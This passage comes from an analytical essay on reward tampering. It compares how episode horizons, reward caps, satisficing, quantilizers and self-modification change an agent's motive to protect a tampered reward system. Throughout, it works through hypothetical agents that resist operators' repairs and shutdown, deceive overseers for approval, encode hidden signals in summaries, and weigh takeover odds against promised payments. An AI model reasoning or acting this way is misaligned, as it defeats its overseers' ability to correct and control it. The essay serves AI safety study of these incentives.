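How much reward the agent would give up to prevent a repair therefore depends on when it would happen. Suppose operators plan to restore the original reward function halfway through a 100-step episode, after which the agent would get no reward. If nothing else can fail, the agent would give up as many as 49 steps of reward to stop them. It would give up nothing to stop a repair planned for just after the episode.

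If the tampering carries over into a new episode, the motive returns, because the agent starts a new sum with 100 steps ahead of it and will again accept a 21-step project. The agent would resist operators least between episodes, when the old sum has ended and the new one hasn't begun.

### A horizon that moves with the agent

Under a rolling horizon, the agent always counts reward over the next m steps, so it never gets closer to the end of its horizon. Ring and Orseau's agents plan this way. With m = 100, an agent in the standard example would accept a 21-step project at its first step, its 90th and its millionth. An agent in a fixed 100-step episode would make the same choice at the start, but after 90 steps it would accept no project.

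The two rules also lead to different reactions to a repair planned for step 150. An agent whose episode ends at step 100 never has a reason to prevent it. An agent with a rolling horizon of 100 steps ignores the repair at first, but after about 50 steps the repair comes within its horizon and begins to reduce the total reward the agent expects. Operators who saw the agent ignore the plan at the start might wrongly conclude that it would cooperate later.

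A very short rolling horizon does limit protection. When m is 16 or less, the agent never gives up a step's reward to remove the standard hazard, and when m is 1, it is as indifferent to protection as an agent with γ = 0.

### What makes the end binding?

The end of an episode removes the motive only if the agent doesn't count reward from later episodes. If an agent in a ten-step episode also counted the next nine episodes in full, it would have the same sum as an agent in a 100-step episode, and it would accept 21 steps of work instead of none.

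The agent must also be unable to delay the end of the episode. A tampering agent that earns 1 per step gains 1 for every step it adds. If the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the agent can't add any unless it also tampers with the step counter. But many episodes end when a particular event occurs, such as an operator pressing a button or a robot reaching its goal. The agent then has the same reason to prevent that event as to prevent a disk failure, since both would stop its reward.

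Finally, the end of an episode removes the motive for protection only if nothing that happens afterwards can change the recorded score. Suppose the agent has collected 100 units of reward, but its objective depends on a record that the computer reads 50 steps after the episode ends. If there is a 1 per cent chance per step that someone corrects the record to 0, the agent expects to lose 39.5 of its 100 units. It would give up its last step's reward to protect the record, even though no new reward can arrive after the end.

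### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) and its physical surroundings to meet these conditions. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

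No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends, BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and then the door opens. The episode also has a time limit, so BoMAI can't prolong it indefinitely by keeping the operator inside.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode's rewards are final. Any influence it gained outside the room would therefore come too late to increase those rewards. An agent like this would have no reason to secure a power station or stop people from switching it off the next day.

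The agent would still have reasons to influence what happens inside the room. If it expected a reward of 1 at each of 40 remaining steps, it would lose 40 units if the operator left, so it would try to persuade the operator to stay. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a longer version of the work, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter consider whether BoMAI might demand high rewards by threatening to cause harm outside. They reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing in the outside world after leaving, though nobody could keep this up for long.

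### What Cohen and colleagues prove

Sealing the room doesn't determine what BoMAI will believe its reward is. Cohen and colleagues point out that the computer stores the reward in memory, which someone could alter later. BoMAI might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would eventually change the stored number. As with the magic box and the camera, BoMAI's experience wouldn't show whether its reward was the number the operator gave or the number the computer stored.

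They solve this by having the agent give the hypothesis about the stored number a lower initial probability. BoMAI's hypotheses are programs that predict its observations and rewards. Each program can use a limited amount of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. BoMAI multiplies a program's initial probability by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit of memory the program can use during the episode. With β = 0.1, a program that needs ten extra units starts out ten billion times less probable, other things being equal.

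A program that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode can wait until the episode is over to compute what happens there. But a program that makes the current reward depend on what the operator will do outside has to simulate those events before it can output the reward, which Cohen and colleagues expect to take more memory.

The paper calls a hypothesis benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode could influence. Its Theorem 5 shows that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign hypotheses approaches 1. The paper also proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes to help it learn.

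These results require the true description of the world to be among BoMAI's hypotheses, which means the agent needs far more computation than any real computer can provide. The safety theorem also assumes that harmful hypotheses that predict accurately enough need more memory than the true one.

As preliminary evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues compared neural networks that performed well on ten simulated control tasks. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks. The smallest network had a width of 8, for a task with three variables, while two tasks with 24 variables used widths of 400 and 1,600. This is weak evidence because the networks chose actions in separate tasks, whereas the assumption concerns programs that predict one world in more or less detail. Cohen and colleagues say they don't claim to settle the matter.

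The safety theorem also doesn't specify when BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They admit that this argument is informal.

The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, so it doesn't cover an agent that has already seized its reward from inside the room. The argument about timing would still apply to such an agent as long as it couldn't change when the episode ended or which rewards counted.

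### The camera that ends the episode

In the grid game that Farquhar and colleagues used to test short horizons, an agent can tamper by blocking the camera, which delays the end of the episode and lets the agent push a second box into the hole.

The standard board is four by four, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 at each step. A second box adds 1 and the extra steps subtract less than 0.5, so blocking the camera increases the total reward whenever the agent can finish in time. A hidden score for the intended behaviour gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box.

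Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), uses a rolling horizon of one step. This alone would not let the agent plan a route to the hole, so MONA adds the overseer's approval to the agent's immediate reward. In the grid game, Farquhar and colleagues calculated this approval from the prospects of an ideal agent that pushes in only one box. The agent learns to approach the hole because each move earns approval, and it has no reason to prepare for a second box.

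They also prove the general result that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent might therefore deceive its overseer if one action was enough to win undeserved approval, but it would have no reason to protect that deception for later.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates for the grid game from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for neural-network agents. After ordinary training, the agents blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA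 made it stop. This suggests that MONA removes the reward for tampering rather than just keeping the agent from discovering it.

They also made tampering harder by using four partly transparent boxes, so that the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned to tamper.

### What does the short horizon cost?

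An agent trained with MONA can plan only as far ahead as its overseer's approval guides it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Without any approval, the agent in the grid game needed a longer horizon to do the task.

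MONA doesn't limit the agent to copying its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But they don't recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, whose tampering they thought people could still detect and correct.

Accurate approval may be hard to provide. Heath replaced the exact calculation with approval from programs that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and tampering. In the best run, the agent never tampered but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The lack of tampering is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned to push one box into a hole has had little chance to learn a more complicated plan.

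Approval can also bring the long horizon back. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only its summary to accept or reject the loan. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary, and MONA prevented this. But the hidden signals returned when the approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and measuring the result. The agent was still maximising an immediate reward, but that reward now depended on what happened later. Similarly, an agent with a one-step horizon would protect a tampered system if its immediate approval measured how long the system later lasted.

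### Can a longer horizon reduce the motive?

A shorter horizon doesn't always make an agent less likely to interfere with its reward. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems that can change the preferences of the people who reward them, and identify three effects of the horizon.

A longer horizon can make new kinds of influence possible. An agent trained with a five-step horizon can't learn to carry out a whole ten-step plan for the sake of its result.

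A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100 but, once his preferences have changed, rates each later one at 100. The total after two steps is 0, so the system gains from influencing him only if it looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where the person's preferences change only once, a long enough horizon always creates this incentive if the best long-run average reward is higher with the change than without it.

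The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can reveal the later drawbacks of influence. A system that recommends articles may get more clicks today by using misleading headlines, but users then lose trust and click less. The system uses these headlines if its horizon is one step, but avoids them if its horizon is longer. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

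The same thing can happen with protection. Suppose an agent in the standard example can, without giving up any reward, switch on a defence that removes the hazard for 20 steps and then destroys the system. The agent does better with the defence if 22 or fewer steps are left, and better without it if 23 or more are left. With 100 steps left, it expects a total reward of 63.4 without the defence and 20 with it. An agent near the end of an episode is therefore less willing to give up reward for protection but more willing to use a defence that causes damage later.

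A longer horizon can also worsen performance. Farquhar and colleagues constructed an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the better path and ends up with a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. Designers therefore can't assume that lengthening the horizon will always improve performance, or that shortening it will always make the agent safer.

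### What if the agent doesn't know which step it is in?

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows how much of the episode remains. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 now but takes 10 from every agent past step 1,000. An agent that cares only about its current reward would press the button if it knew it was at an early step. If it thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance it was past step 1,000, it would leave the button alone, because it might be one of the agents that lose 10.

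Uncertainty about an episode's length can have a similar effect, because even a small chance of a long episode can restore the motive for protection. An agent that knows it has ten steps left won't give up one of them to remove the standard hazard. Suppose instead that it sees a 99 per cent chance of ten steps and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. Its expected total reward is 10.5 if it never builds protection, 18.4 if it waits ten steps and builds protection only if the episode continues, and 18.7 if it builds protection immediately.

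The post suggests that an agent like BoMAI might avoid this problem because it plans using only its most probable hypothesis. In the example, it would ignore the 1 per cent chance and leave the system unprotected. One commenter objects that this works only when the troublesome hypothesis is less likely. If the agent thought a 1,000-step episode was more probable, it would plan for that and ignore the chance of a short one.

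### Would agents cooperate across episodes?

Agents that each count only their own reward might also help one another across episodes if they treat their own choices as evidence of what their predecessors chose. In another version of the button example, pressing gives the current agent 1 and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. An agent that reasons this way expects a total of −9 if it presses and 0 if it doesn't, so it leaves the button alone.

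This reasoning could lead each episode's agent to protect a tampered reward system for the next agent. Suppose each episode lasts ten steps, and the tampered system works in the next episode only if the agent spends its last step on maintenance. Each agent would earn 9 if they all did this, but every agent after the first would earn 0 if none did.

By its last step, though, the agent has seen that its system works, so it knows that its predecessor did the maintenance, and its own choice can't give it any more evidence about this. It gets a reward of 10 if it skips the maintenance and 9 if it doesn't, so an agent that reasons from what it now knows will skip it. The chain continues only if each agent follows the policy it would have wanted every agent to adopt before it knew whether its own system worked. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers a similar case, in which an agent gives up reward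 to benefit an earlier one because it thinks its own existence might have depended on its willingness to do so.

The post proposes a "dumb decision theory" to rule out these forms of cooperation. An agent that followed it would never cooperate with its copies, doubt which step it was in, or give up anything to benefit its past selves. Causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its choice can bring about, has most of these properties. However, an agent that used it might see that agents with other decision theories would get more reward in some future situations, and change its reasoning to match. An agent that counted only reward from the current episode would have less reason to do this, since the change would have to increase its reward before the episode ended.

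Another commenter thinks that common training methods already discourage such cooperation. These methods reinforce individual actions that lead to more reward, so an agent trained on suitable examples should learn to take the extra reward for itself. Training many agents and keeping the most successful ones might instead favour groups that cooperate. The commenter still worries about agents that are unsure of their situation, because training might give them no reason to ignore that uncertainty.

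## Does a cap on total reward make the agent stop?

A cap on total reward removes the agent's reason to protect its tampered system once the agent has reached the cap, provided that it is certain it has done so and nobody can take the reward back. Until then, the agent still has a reason to protect the system.

A cap on the return isn't enough to make the agent stop. The discounted sum is capped, and with γ = 0.99, an agent has collected 99.996 of a possible 100 units after 1,000 rewarded steps, as valued from its first step. But discounting has shrunk the value of all its remaining options by the same factor, so they rank as they did at the start, and the agent would still give up 34 steps of reward to remove the standard hazard.

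### How much protection does the agent want before the cap is full?

Suppose an agent's total reward is capped at 50, the agent can write any number as its reward, and its computer adds that number to a total nobody can change. Before the agent writes 50, it could still lose all 50 units, so it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from writing the number. Afterward, its return is 50 whatever happens, so it has no reason to resist shutdown or repair. It also has no reason to stop acting, because every later action gives the same return. What it does then depends on how its program breaks ties.

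If the reward can't exceed 1 per step, the agent needs at least fifty steps to reach the cap. In the standard example, its expected capped total without protection is 39.5, the same as the expected total of a fifty-step episode.

If the agent first spends k steps on protection and the system survives those steps, the agent is certain to fill the cap. The plan is therefore worth 0.99ᵏ × 50, which is more than 39.5 when k is 23 or less.

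| Cap, B | Expected capped total without protection | Most unrewarded steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.97 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.56 | 4 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 23 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 229 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 916 |

Without protection, an agent in a 100-step episode and an agent with a cap of 100 both expect a total reward of 63.4. The episodic agent will spend at most 21 steps on protection, while the capped agent will spend up to 45, because each step of work takes away one of the episodic agent's rewarded steps but only delays the capped agent's reward.

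The amount of work the agent will accept depends on how much more reward it needs to reach the cap. With a cap of 50 units, it accepts up to 23 steps of work at the start, 4 steps once it has collected 40 units, and none when it needs three units or fewer. Operators would therefore meet less resistance as the agent neared the cap. This doesn't help them much if the cap is very high, since an agent that needs a million units will be protective for at least most of a million steps.

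### Can the agent be sure that its reward counts?

So far, a reward has counted permanently once the agent received it. Suppose instead that the return depends on what a stored record shows in the distant future, and that at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that someone permanently corrects the record to 0. Without protection, the agent will almost certainly lose all 50 units. If it undertakes a k-step project to protect the record, it keeps them with probability 0.99ᵏ, so it would accept a project of any length, as an averaging agent would.

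Thornley calls achieving a goal in a way that secures it against later loss "banking", and thinks almost all goals allow it. An AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips it creates banks its progress with every paperclip. An AI that cares about how many paperclips exist in the year 3000 could try to bank them by launching them into space. A capped sum of rewards received is like the goal of creating paperclips. A cap on a record that can be corrected is more like the goal of having paperclips in the year 3000, and banking that kind of goal may require a lot of infrastructure.

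Even if nobody can change the total, the agent may doubt that its rewards counted. Its memory of collecting them could be false, for example. Let ε be the probability it gives to having collected nothing so far. With a cap of 50, its expected return is

(1 − ε) × 50 + ε × (expected capped total from starting again)

The agent can affect only the second part, so it can gain at most 50ε. If ε is one in a million, this is 0.00005 of one step's reward. The agent would still pursue this gain, because nothing else it could do would increase its return. Since ε multiplies the value of every option equally, it doesn't affect how they rank. The agent would act as if it had collected nothing, accept up to 23 steps of protection work and then collect another 50 units. If it still had any doubt after that, it would start again.

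Nick Bostrom used this kind of argument in *Superintelligence* to show that modest goals could lead to unlimited building. In the version that *Superintelligence 12* summarises, an agent that only wants ten paperclips always does better by becoming more certain that it has ten than by stopping. Bostrom imagines such an agent building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed. John Danaher, who summarises the argument for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, doesn't know what to make of it because it relies on so many remote possibilities, though he adds that they might be less remote for an advanced AI.

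The calculation supports Bostrom's claim that a small doubt is enough to keep the agent working, but only if the work can reduce the doubt without creating a greater risk. If no action can reduce its doubt, all its options have the same value again.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a superintelligent AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. Even after painting it, the AI could doubt that the car was red and use extra energy to make sure. It could then build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue.

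### What would a small cost change?

The agent would eventually stop checking if each step carried a small penalty, because the expected gain from another check would fall below that penalty. Let ε be the agent's estimate of the chance that its 50 units of reward are missing, starting at 1 per cent. Suppose each check takes one step, carries a penalty of 0.001 units and halves ε. A check is worth 25ε units, so the agent stops once ε falls below 0.00004, which takes eight checks, whereas without the penalty it would never stop.

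A penalty this small would hardly affect protection before the agent reaches the cap. A ten-step project raises the expected total reward from 39.5 to 45.2, so only a penalty above 0.57 per step would discourage it.

The computer also has to subtract the penalty after it applies the cap. If it subtracted the penalty from the running total first, the agent could offset the penalty for a thousand checks by collecting one more reward of 1. And an agent that controls its reward process might set the penalty to 0. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says it is unclear how designers could give an agent people's sense that using energy is bad.

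Even a penalty that the agent can't remove may fail if it applies only to the agent's own work. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, argues that a lazy agent might build a harder-working one to do its work. In the example above, the agent still has about 0.002 at stake after its eight checks. If it could launch a helper in one step, for a penalty of 0.001, and the helper could remove the remaining doubt, the agent would launch it. The helper might then work forever.

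*Can we just make it lazy?* adds that such an AI wouldn't mind curing its own laziness if that were easy. The supplement predicts that training an AI to be lazy would produce only a superficial change, which would disappear as the AI became more capable. It bases this on general lessons from earlier research and gives no experiment that tests it. The argument about helpers applies even if the agent stays lazy.

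One reader of *Superintelligence 12* suggests giving an AI a fixed limit on the energy it may use. This would limit the damage, but an agent with some remaining doubt and no penalty for effort would have a reason to use its whole allowance. A penalty would lead it to choose to stop earlier.

### A goal that the agent can reach only once

Ring and Orseau study a goal-seeking agent whose total return can never exceed 1. The agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which it can do only once. The weight on that utility halves with each step of delay, so reaching the goal in three steps is worth 1/8 and reaching it in ten is worth about 1/1,000.

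Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will also use the delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. If three false observations would satisfy the goal and achieving it without the box takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once it believes there is more than a 1-in-128 chance that the box exists.

The reward-maximising agent could fake its reward and still see everything else. The goal-seeking agent generally has to replace its observations of the world with false ones, so it can't watch for threats meanwhile. Ring and Orseau therefore think it will probably either look first for a safe state in which it can use the box for long enough (by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating) or pursue the goal in the real world, where it can still see what is happening. If pursuing the goal in the real world is dangerous, it may go back to preferring the box.

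The outcome reportedly depends heavily on the goal, but the weights on later rewards also matter. Because the value of success halves with each step, a step of preparation is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the agent's chance of finishing. With a 1 per cent hazard per step, the agent would survive three steps in the box 97 per cent of the time, so it wouldn't prepare. It would choose the ten-step honest route only if its chance of completing the three-step deception was less than 1/128 of its chance of completing the honest route. An agent with the same goal and a longer horizon would have much more reason to get to safety first.

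Ring and Orseau conclude that their goal-seeking agent, like the reward-maximising one, becomes a "mere survival agent". But it needs to survive only until it reaches its goal, because no later action can add to its return. It also has no reason to keep checking whether it has reached the goal, which is defined entirely by its own observations. Bostrom's paperclip-maker stays unsure because its goal is about paperclips, which it can observe only imperfectly.

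### What if the agent accepts anything good enough?

A capped-sum agent still maximises, since it picks the action with the highest expected capped total. Another approach is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an agent that is content when its expected utility reaches a target. If the target is nine paperclips, the agent is content once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten. Its remaining doubt doesn't give it a reason to count them again.

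The difference between this agent and a capped one is the order of two operations:

satisficer's measure = min(expected number of paperclips, 9)

capped agent's measure = expected value of min(number of paperclips, 9)

One commenter points out that the satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. The capped agent would value this gamble at almost nothing and prefer to make nine paperclips.

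Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily turn into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, so it produces at least as much expected utility as a satisficer would. For a satisficer with a complicated task, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach its target.

A commenter gives an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he offers her 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5 on average. As a maximiser, she would wait for the 10 and expect 9, so she meets her target only by rewriting herself before the toss.

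With a cap of 9, Sally would value 9 and 10 paperclips equally, so she would expect 8.5 either way and have no reason to change. Other commenters make a similar objection, and Armstrong agrees that an agent with a capped utility doesn't have this problem, though he notes that such an agent is already a maximiser. His argument also doesn't apply to a satisficer that already expects to meet its target, or to one that chooses a whole strategy in advance, since Sally could then plan to refuse the 9.

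Satisficing also does not determine which acceptable option the agent picks. In the standard example, the expected total reward without protection or a cap is 100. An agent with a target of 90 could either leave the system alone or build protection, since both would meet the target. Danaher reports that Bostrom raises the same problem for an agent that accepts any plan with a 95 per cent chance of success, because nothing ensures that it will choose a plan people would find sensible.

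One apparent remedy is to require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the target again. A reply in the discussion of Armstrong's post points out that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, because no new information could then lower its expectations. With a tampering agent, either outcome might be fairly safe.

### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a different proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in its place. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps a top share q, and picks from that share at random, weighting each action by its probability in the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

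A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected reward, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one base action in a million is to build a fortress around the reward channel, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 builds one at most once in 100,000 choices on average, however much reward the fortress would secure. Ordinary protection would be much more common. If 5 per cent of base actions made a backup, and these ranked highest, the quantilizer would make a backup half the time.

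If a full cap makes all actions give the same return, a quantilizer that breaks ties at random follows the base distribution. Even the most useful check becomes at most ten times as likely as under that distribution, so a tiny doubt doesn't lead to a lifetime of checking. This guarantee weakens over several steps if the agent quantilizes each one separately, because a particular three-step plan can then become up to 1,000 times as likely.

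Designers would also need a base distribution that is already safe and a way to train an agent to choose like this. In a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI calls this training an open problem.

### Are AIs with cheaply satisfied preferences safer?

Developers might be able to give an AI what it wants before it has any reason to take it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends doing this when an unintended preference is easy to satisfy. Its main candidate is a desire for reward. Developers could give an AI a high score for each task unless they caught it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. The essay compares this to hunger, which seldom leads people to steal if they can easily get food.

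To find a large enough payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. If all its unintended preferences were cheap to satisfy, it should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded

0.99 × (probability it gives to developers paying as promised)

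An AI that trusted the promise completely would need a chance above 99 per cent, while one that trusted it 50 per cent would need a chance above 49.5 per cent. When the essay's author tried a similar choice on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, so it is unclear how well developers could find the right payment.

The procedure assumes that developers can satisfy the AI's preferences separately in each task. This fits an agent that counts only reward from the current episode, or one that can reach its cap on total reward with a single reward. If an agent adds up reward over all future time, giving it the maximum reward at every step would remove its reason to tamper for a higher reward, but it would still have reason to make sure the rewards continue.

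*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AIs so that each additional unit of resources matters less to them. Such a risk-averse AI would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. In an example on Forethought's website, an AI that is not risk-averse has an even chance of taking control of the universe, so developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate. A risk-averse AI might accept a modest payment.

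A cap can make an agent turn down large gambles, as risk aversion would. Suppose total reward is capped at 50, and an agent that has earned nothing yet can take either a certain 45 units or an even chance of 1,000. The cap lowers the gamble's expected value from 500 to 25, so the agent takes the certain 45. Below the cap, however, the agent is not risk-averse. It values a 95 per cent chance of 50 units at 47.5 and would choose that over the certain 45.

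Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that payments won't restrain an AI that is almost certain to succeed in a rebellion. One reader objects that preventing risky early rebellions would also remove the warnings they provide. The reply is that an AI could give a similar warning by revealing its misalignment in exchange for payment. Another reader thinks AIs need diminishing returns to keep them from using all the world's resources to make sure they have finished a task. A cap is an extreme case of diminishing returns, but a capped agent would still use those resources if it had some doubt that it had finished and put no value on the resources themselves.

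Redwood Research's essay acknowledges that satisfying an AI's cheap preferences could make it less useful. An AI that wants reward might keep trying after its code fails a tenth test, but give up if its reward is already secure. Satisfying cheap preferences could also give more ambitious ones greater influence. In the essay's simplified example, 90 per cent of an AI's motivation is cheap to satisfy and 10 per cent is ambitious. Once developers satisfy the cheap part, the ambitious part determines almost everything the AI does. The AI would still fear being caught more than a wholly ambitious AI would, because it would lose the payments that satisfy its cheap preferences.

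*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the general objection that an AI with many preferences will have a use for all available resources if just one of those preferences can never be fully satisfied. For example, a capped-sum agent that also gives a weight of one in a million to making paperclips will put all its effort into paperclips once it reaches its cap. This objection doesn't apply to an agent whose only goal is the capped sum.

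According to the supplement, a satisfiable AI may still need a lot to be satisfied. One that wanted only the resources of a few solar systems would start by taking Earth's, and it might see people as a threat because they could build a rival. Similarly, a tampering agent with a high cap may do great damage before it has collected enough reward to lose interest.

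## Could the agent tamper with the summing rule as well?

An agent that can rewrite its reward program may also be able to rewrite the code that sums its rewards. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whether it judges the change by its current summing rule or by the new one. An agent that judges by its current rule will usually keep it, but may still gain a great deal by running faster.

### Four things to change

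So far, the agent has controlled only the reward at each step. For example, in *AIXIjs* (2017), a JavaScript demonstration of idealised agents, an agent moves around a grid and can visit a tile that lets it replace every later reward with the largest whole number JavaScript can safely store, roughly 10¹⁶. Such a large reward doesn't make the agent more protective, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves its preferences unchanged.

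*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, distinguishes changing the reward function from changing the signal the learning algorithm receives, for example by setting the memory register that holds the reward. The agent could go further and change the stored return, the number its program computes from the rewards. It could also change the parameters of the summing rule, such as the discount factor, the cap or the signal that ends an episode. Finally, it could leave the rule alone and speed itself up so that more steps fit into each second.

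### Overwriting the stored return

Some people in online discussions of AI safety argue that an agent would overwrite its return and then stop, which would make it useless but harmless. The agent is trying to maximise its return, and individual rewards matter only because they contribute to it. An agent that fixed each reward at its maximum could still get a low return if someone switched it off. But if it replaced the return itself with the largest number its computer could store, nothing could reduce it.

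One reply was that the agent could never be certain its plan would work, so it might use every computer it could reach to make sure. The same residual doubt can keep a capped agent acting. The argument's proposer answered that the overwritten number no longer depends on any prediction, so doubt can't lower it. The proposer later withdrew most of the argument, having become convinced that trained agents need not aim at reward.

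The reply and the answer describe the agent at different times. Before the agent overwrites anything, it still calculates expected returns, so doubt about the plan gives it a reason to prepare. Afterwards, the program that would have responded to doubt is gone. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing whether the agent would choose to overwrite its return, which depends on what it maximises.

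Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can protect its tampered system in ten steps. Its program stores a forecast of the return for each plan and picks the plan with the highest forecast. The expected return is 81.8 if it protects the system and 50.3 if it leaves the system alone. If the agent sets every forecast to 10¹⁶, all plans tie and it may never build the protection. So if it ranks futures by its present objective, the discounted sum of the rewards it will receive, it expects to lose up to 31.5 by overwriting its forecasts.

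An agent that maximises the number in memory would overwrite it. What it did next would depend on which reading of that number matters. If only the next reading matters, the agent has nothing left to gain after it. If a reading in the distant future matters, the agent has to guard the memory, just as a capped agent has to guard a record that people can correct. Even an agent with nothing left to gain might not stop, because its behaviour depends on how its program chooses between equally good actions, and any defences it launched earlier could keep running.

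The agent could also edit its beliefs so that it predicted no failures. Its forecast for the unprotected system would rise from 50.3 to 100, but the system would still fail as often as before. An agent that judged this edit by its present beliefs would expect it to reduce its reward, since its edited self would see no need to protect the system.

The agent could also raise the largest number it can store by adding memory. Another forum post, *why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards*, imagines a superintelligence that turns the universe into one enormous processor for handling numbers so that it can give itself a larger reward. Each extra bit doubles the largest whole number the agent can store. With γ = 0.99 and the standard hazard, the agent would go without reward for up to 34 steps to add one bit. If every bit took no longer than that, adding another would always be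 better than starting to collect, so the agent would have no best plan. The post proposes an agent that cares only about rewards of 0 or 1. This agent has no use for larger numbers, but it still has a reason to raise its chance of receiving a 1.

### Which rule does the agent judge by?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses agents that can rewrite their own utility function, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each step. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

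- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. Always installing the function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for it.
- An ignorant agent uses its present function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it changes. It is indifferent to self-modification and could damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts how its modified self would act. It doesn't use the command, because an agent that was satisfied with any position would win fewer games.

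Everitt, Filan and colleagues keep γ fixed, but the same three ways of judging also apply to an offer to change it. Suppose again that an agent with γ = 0.99 controls its reward and can build protection in ten steps.

| Agent | Offered γ = 0.9 | Offered γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | refuses, because its return would be 9.2 instead of 81.8 | accepts, because its return would be 895 |
| Ignorant | indifferent | indifferent |
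| Realistic | refuses, because its new self wouldn't build protection, leaving 50.3 instead of 81.8 | indifferent, because its new self would build the same protection |

The hedonistic agent raises γ because its rewards are positive, and the higher γ makes it more protective. If the highest reward it could write were −0.1, it would lower γ to 0, because that would make its return −0.1 instead of about −5.

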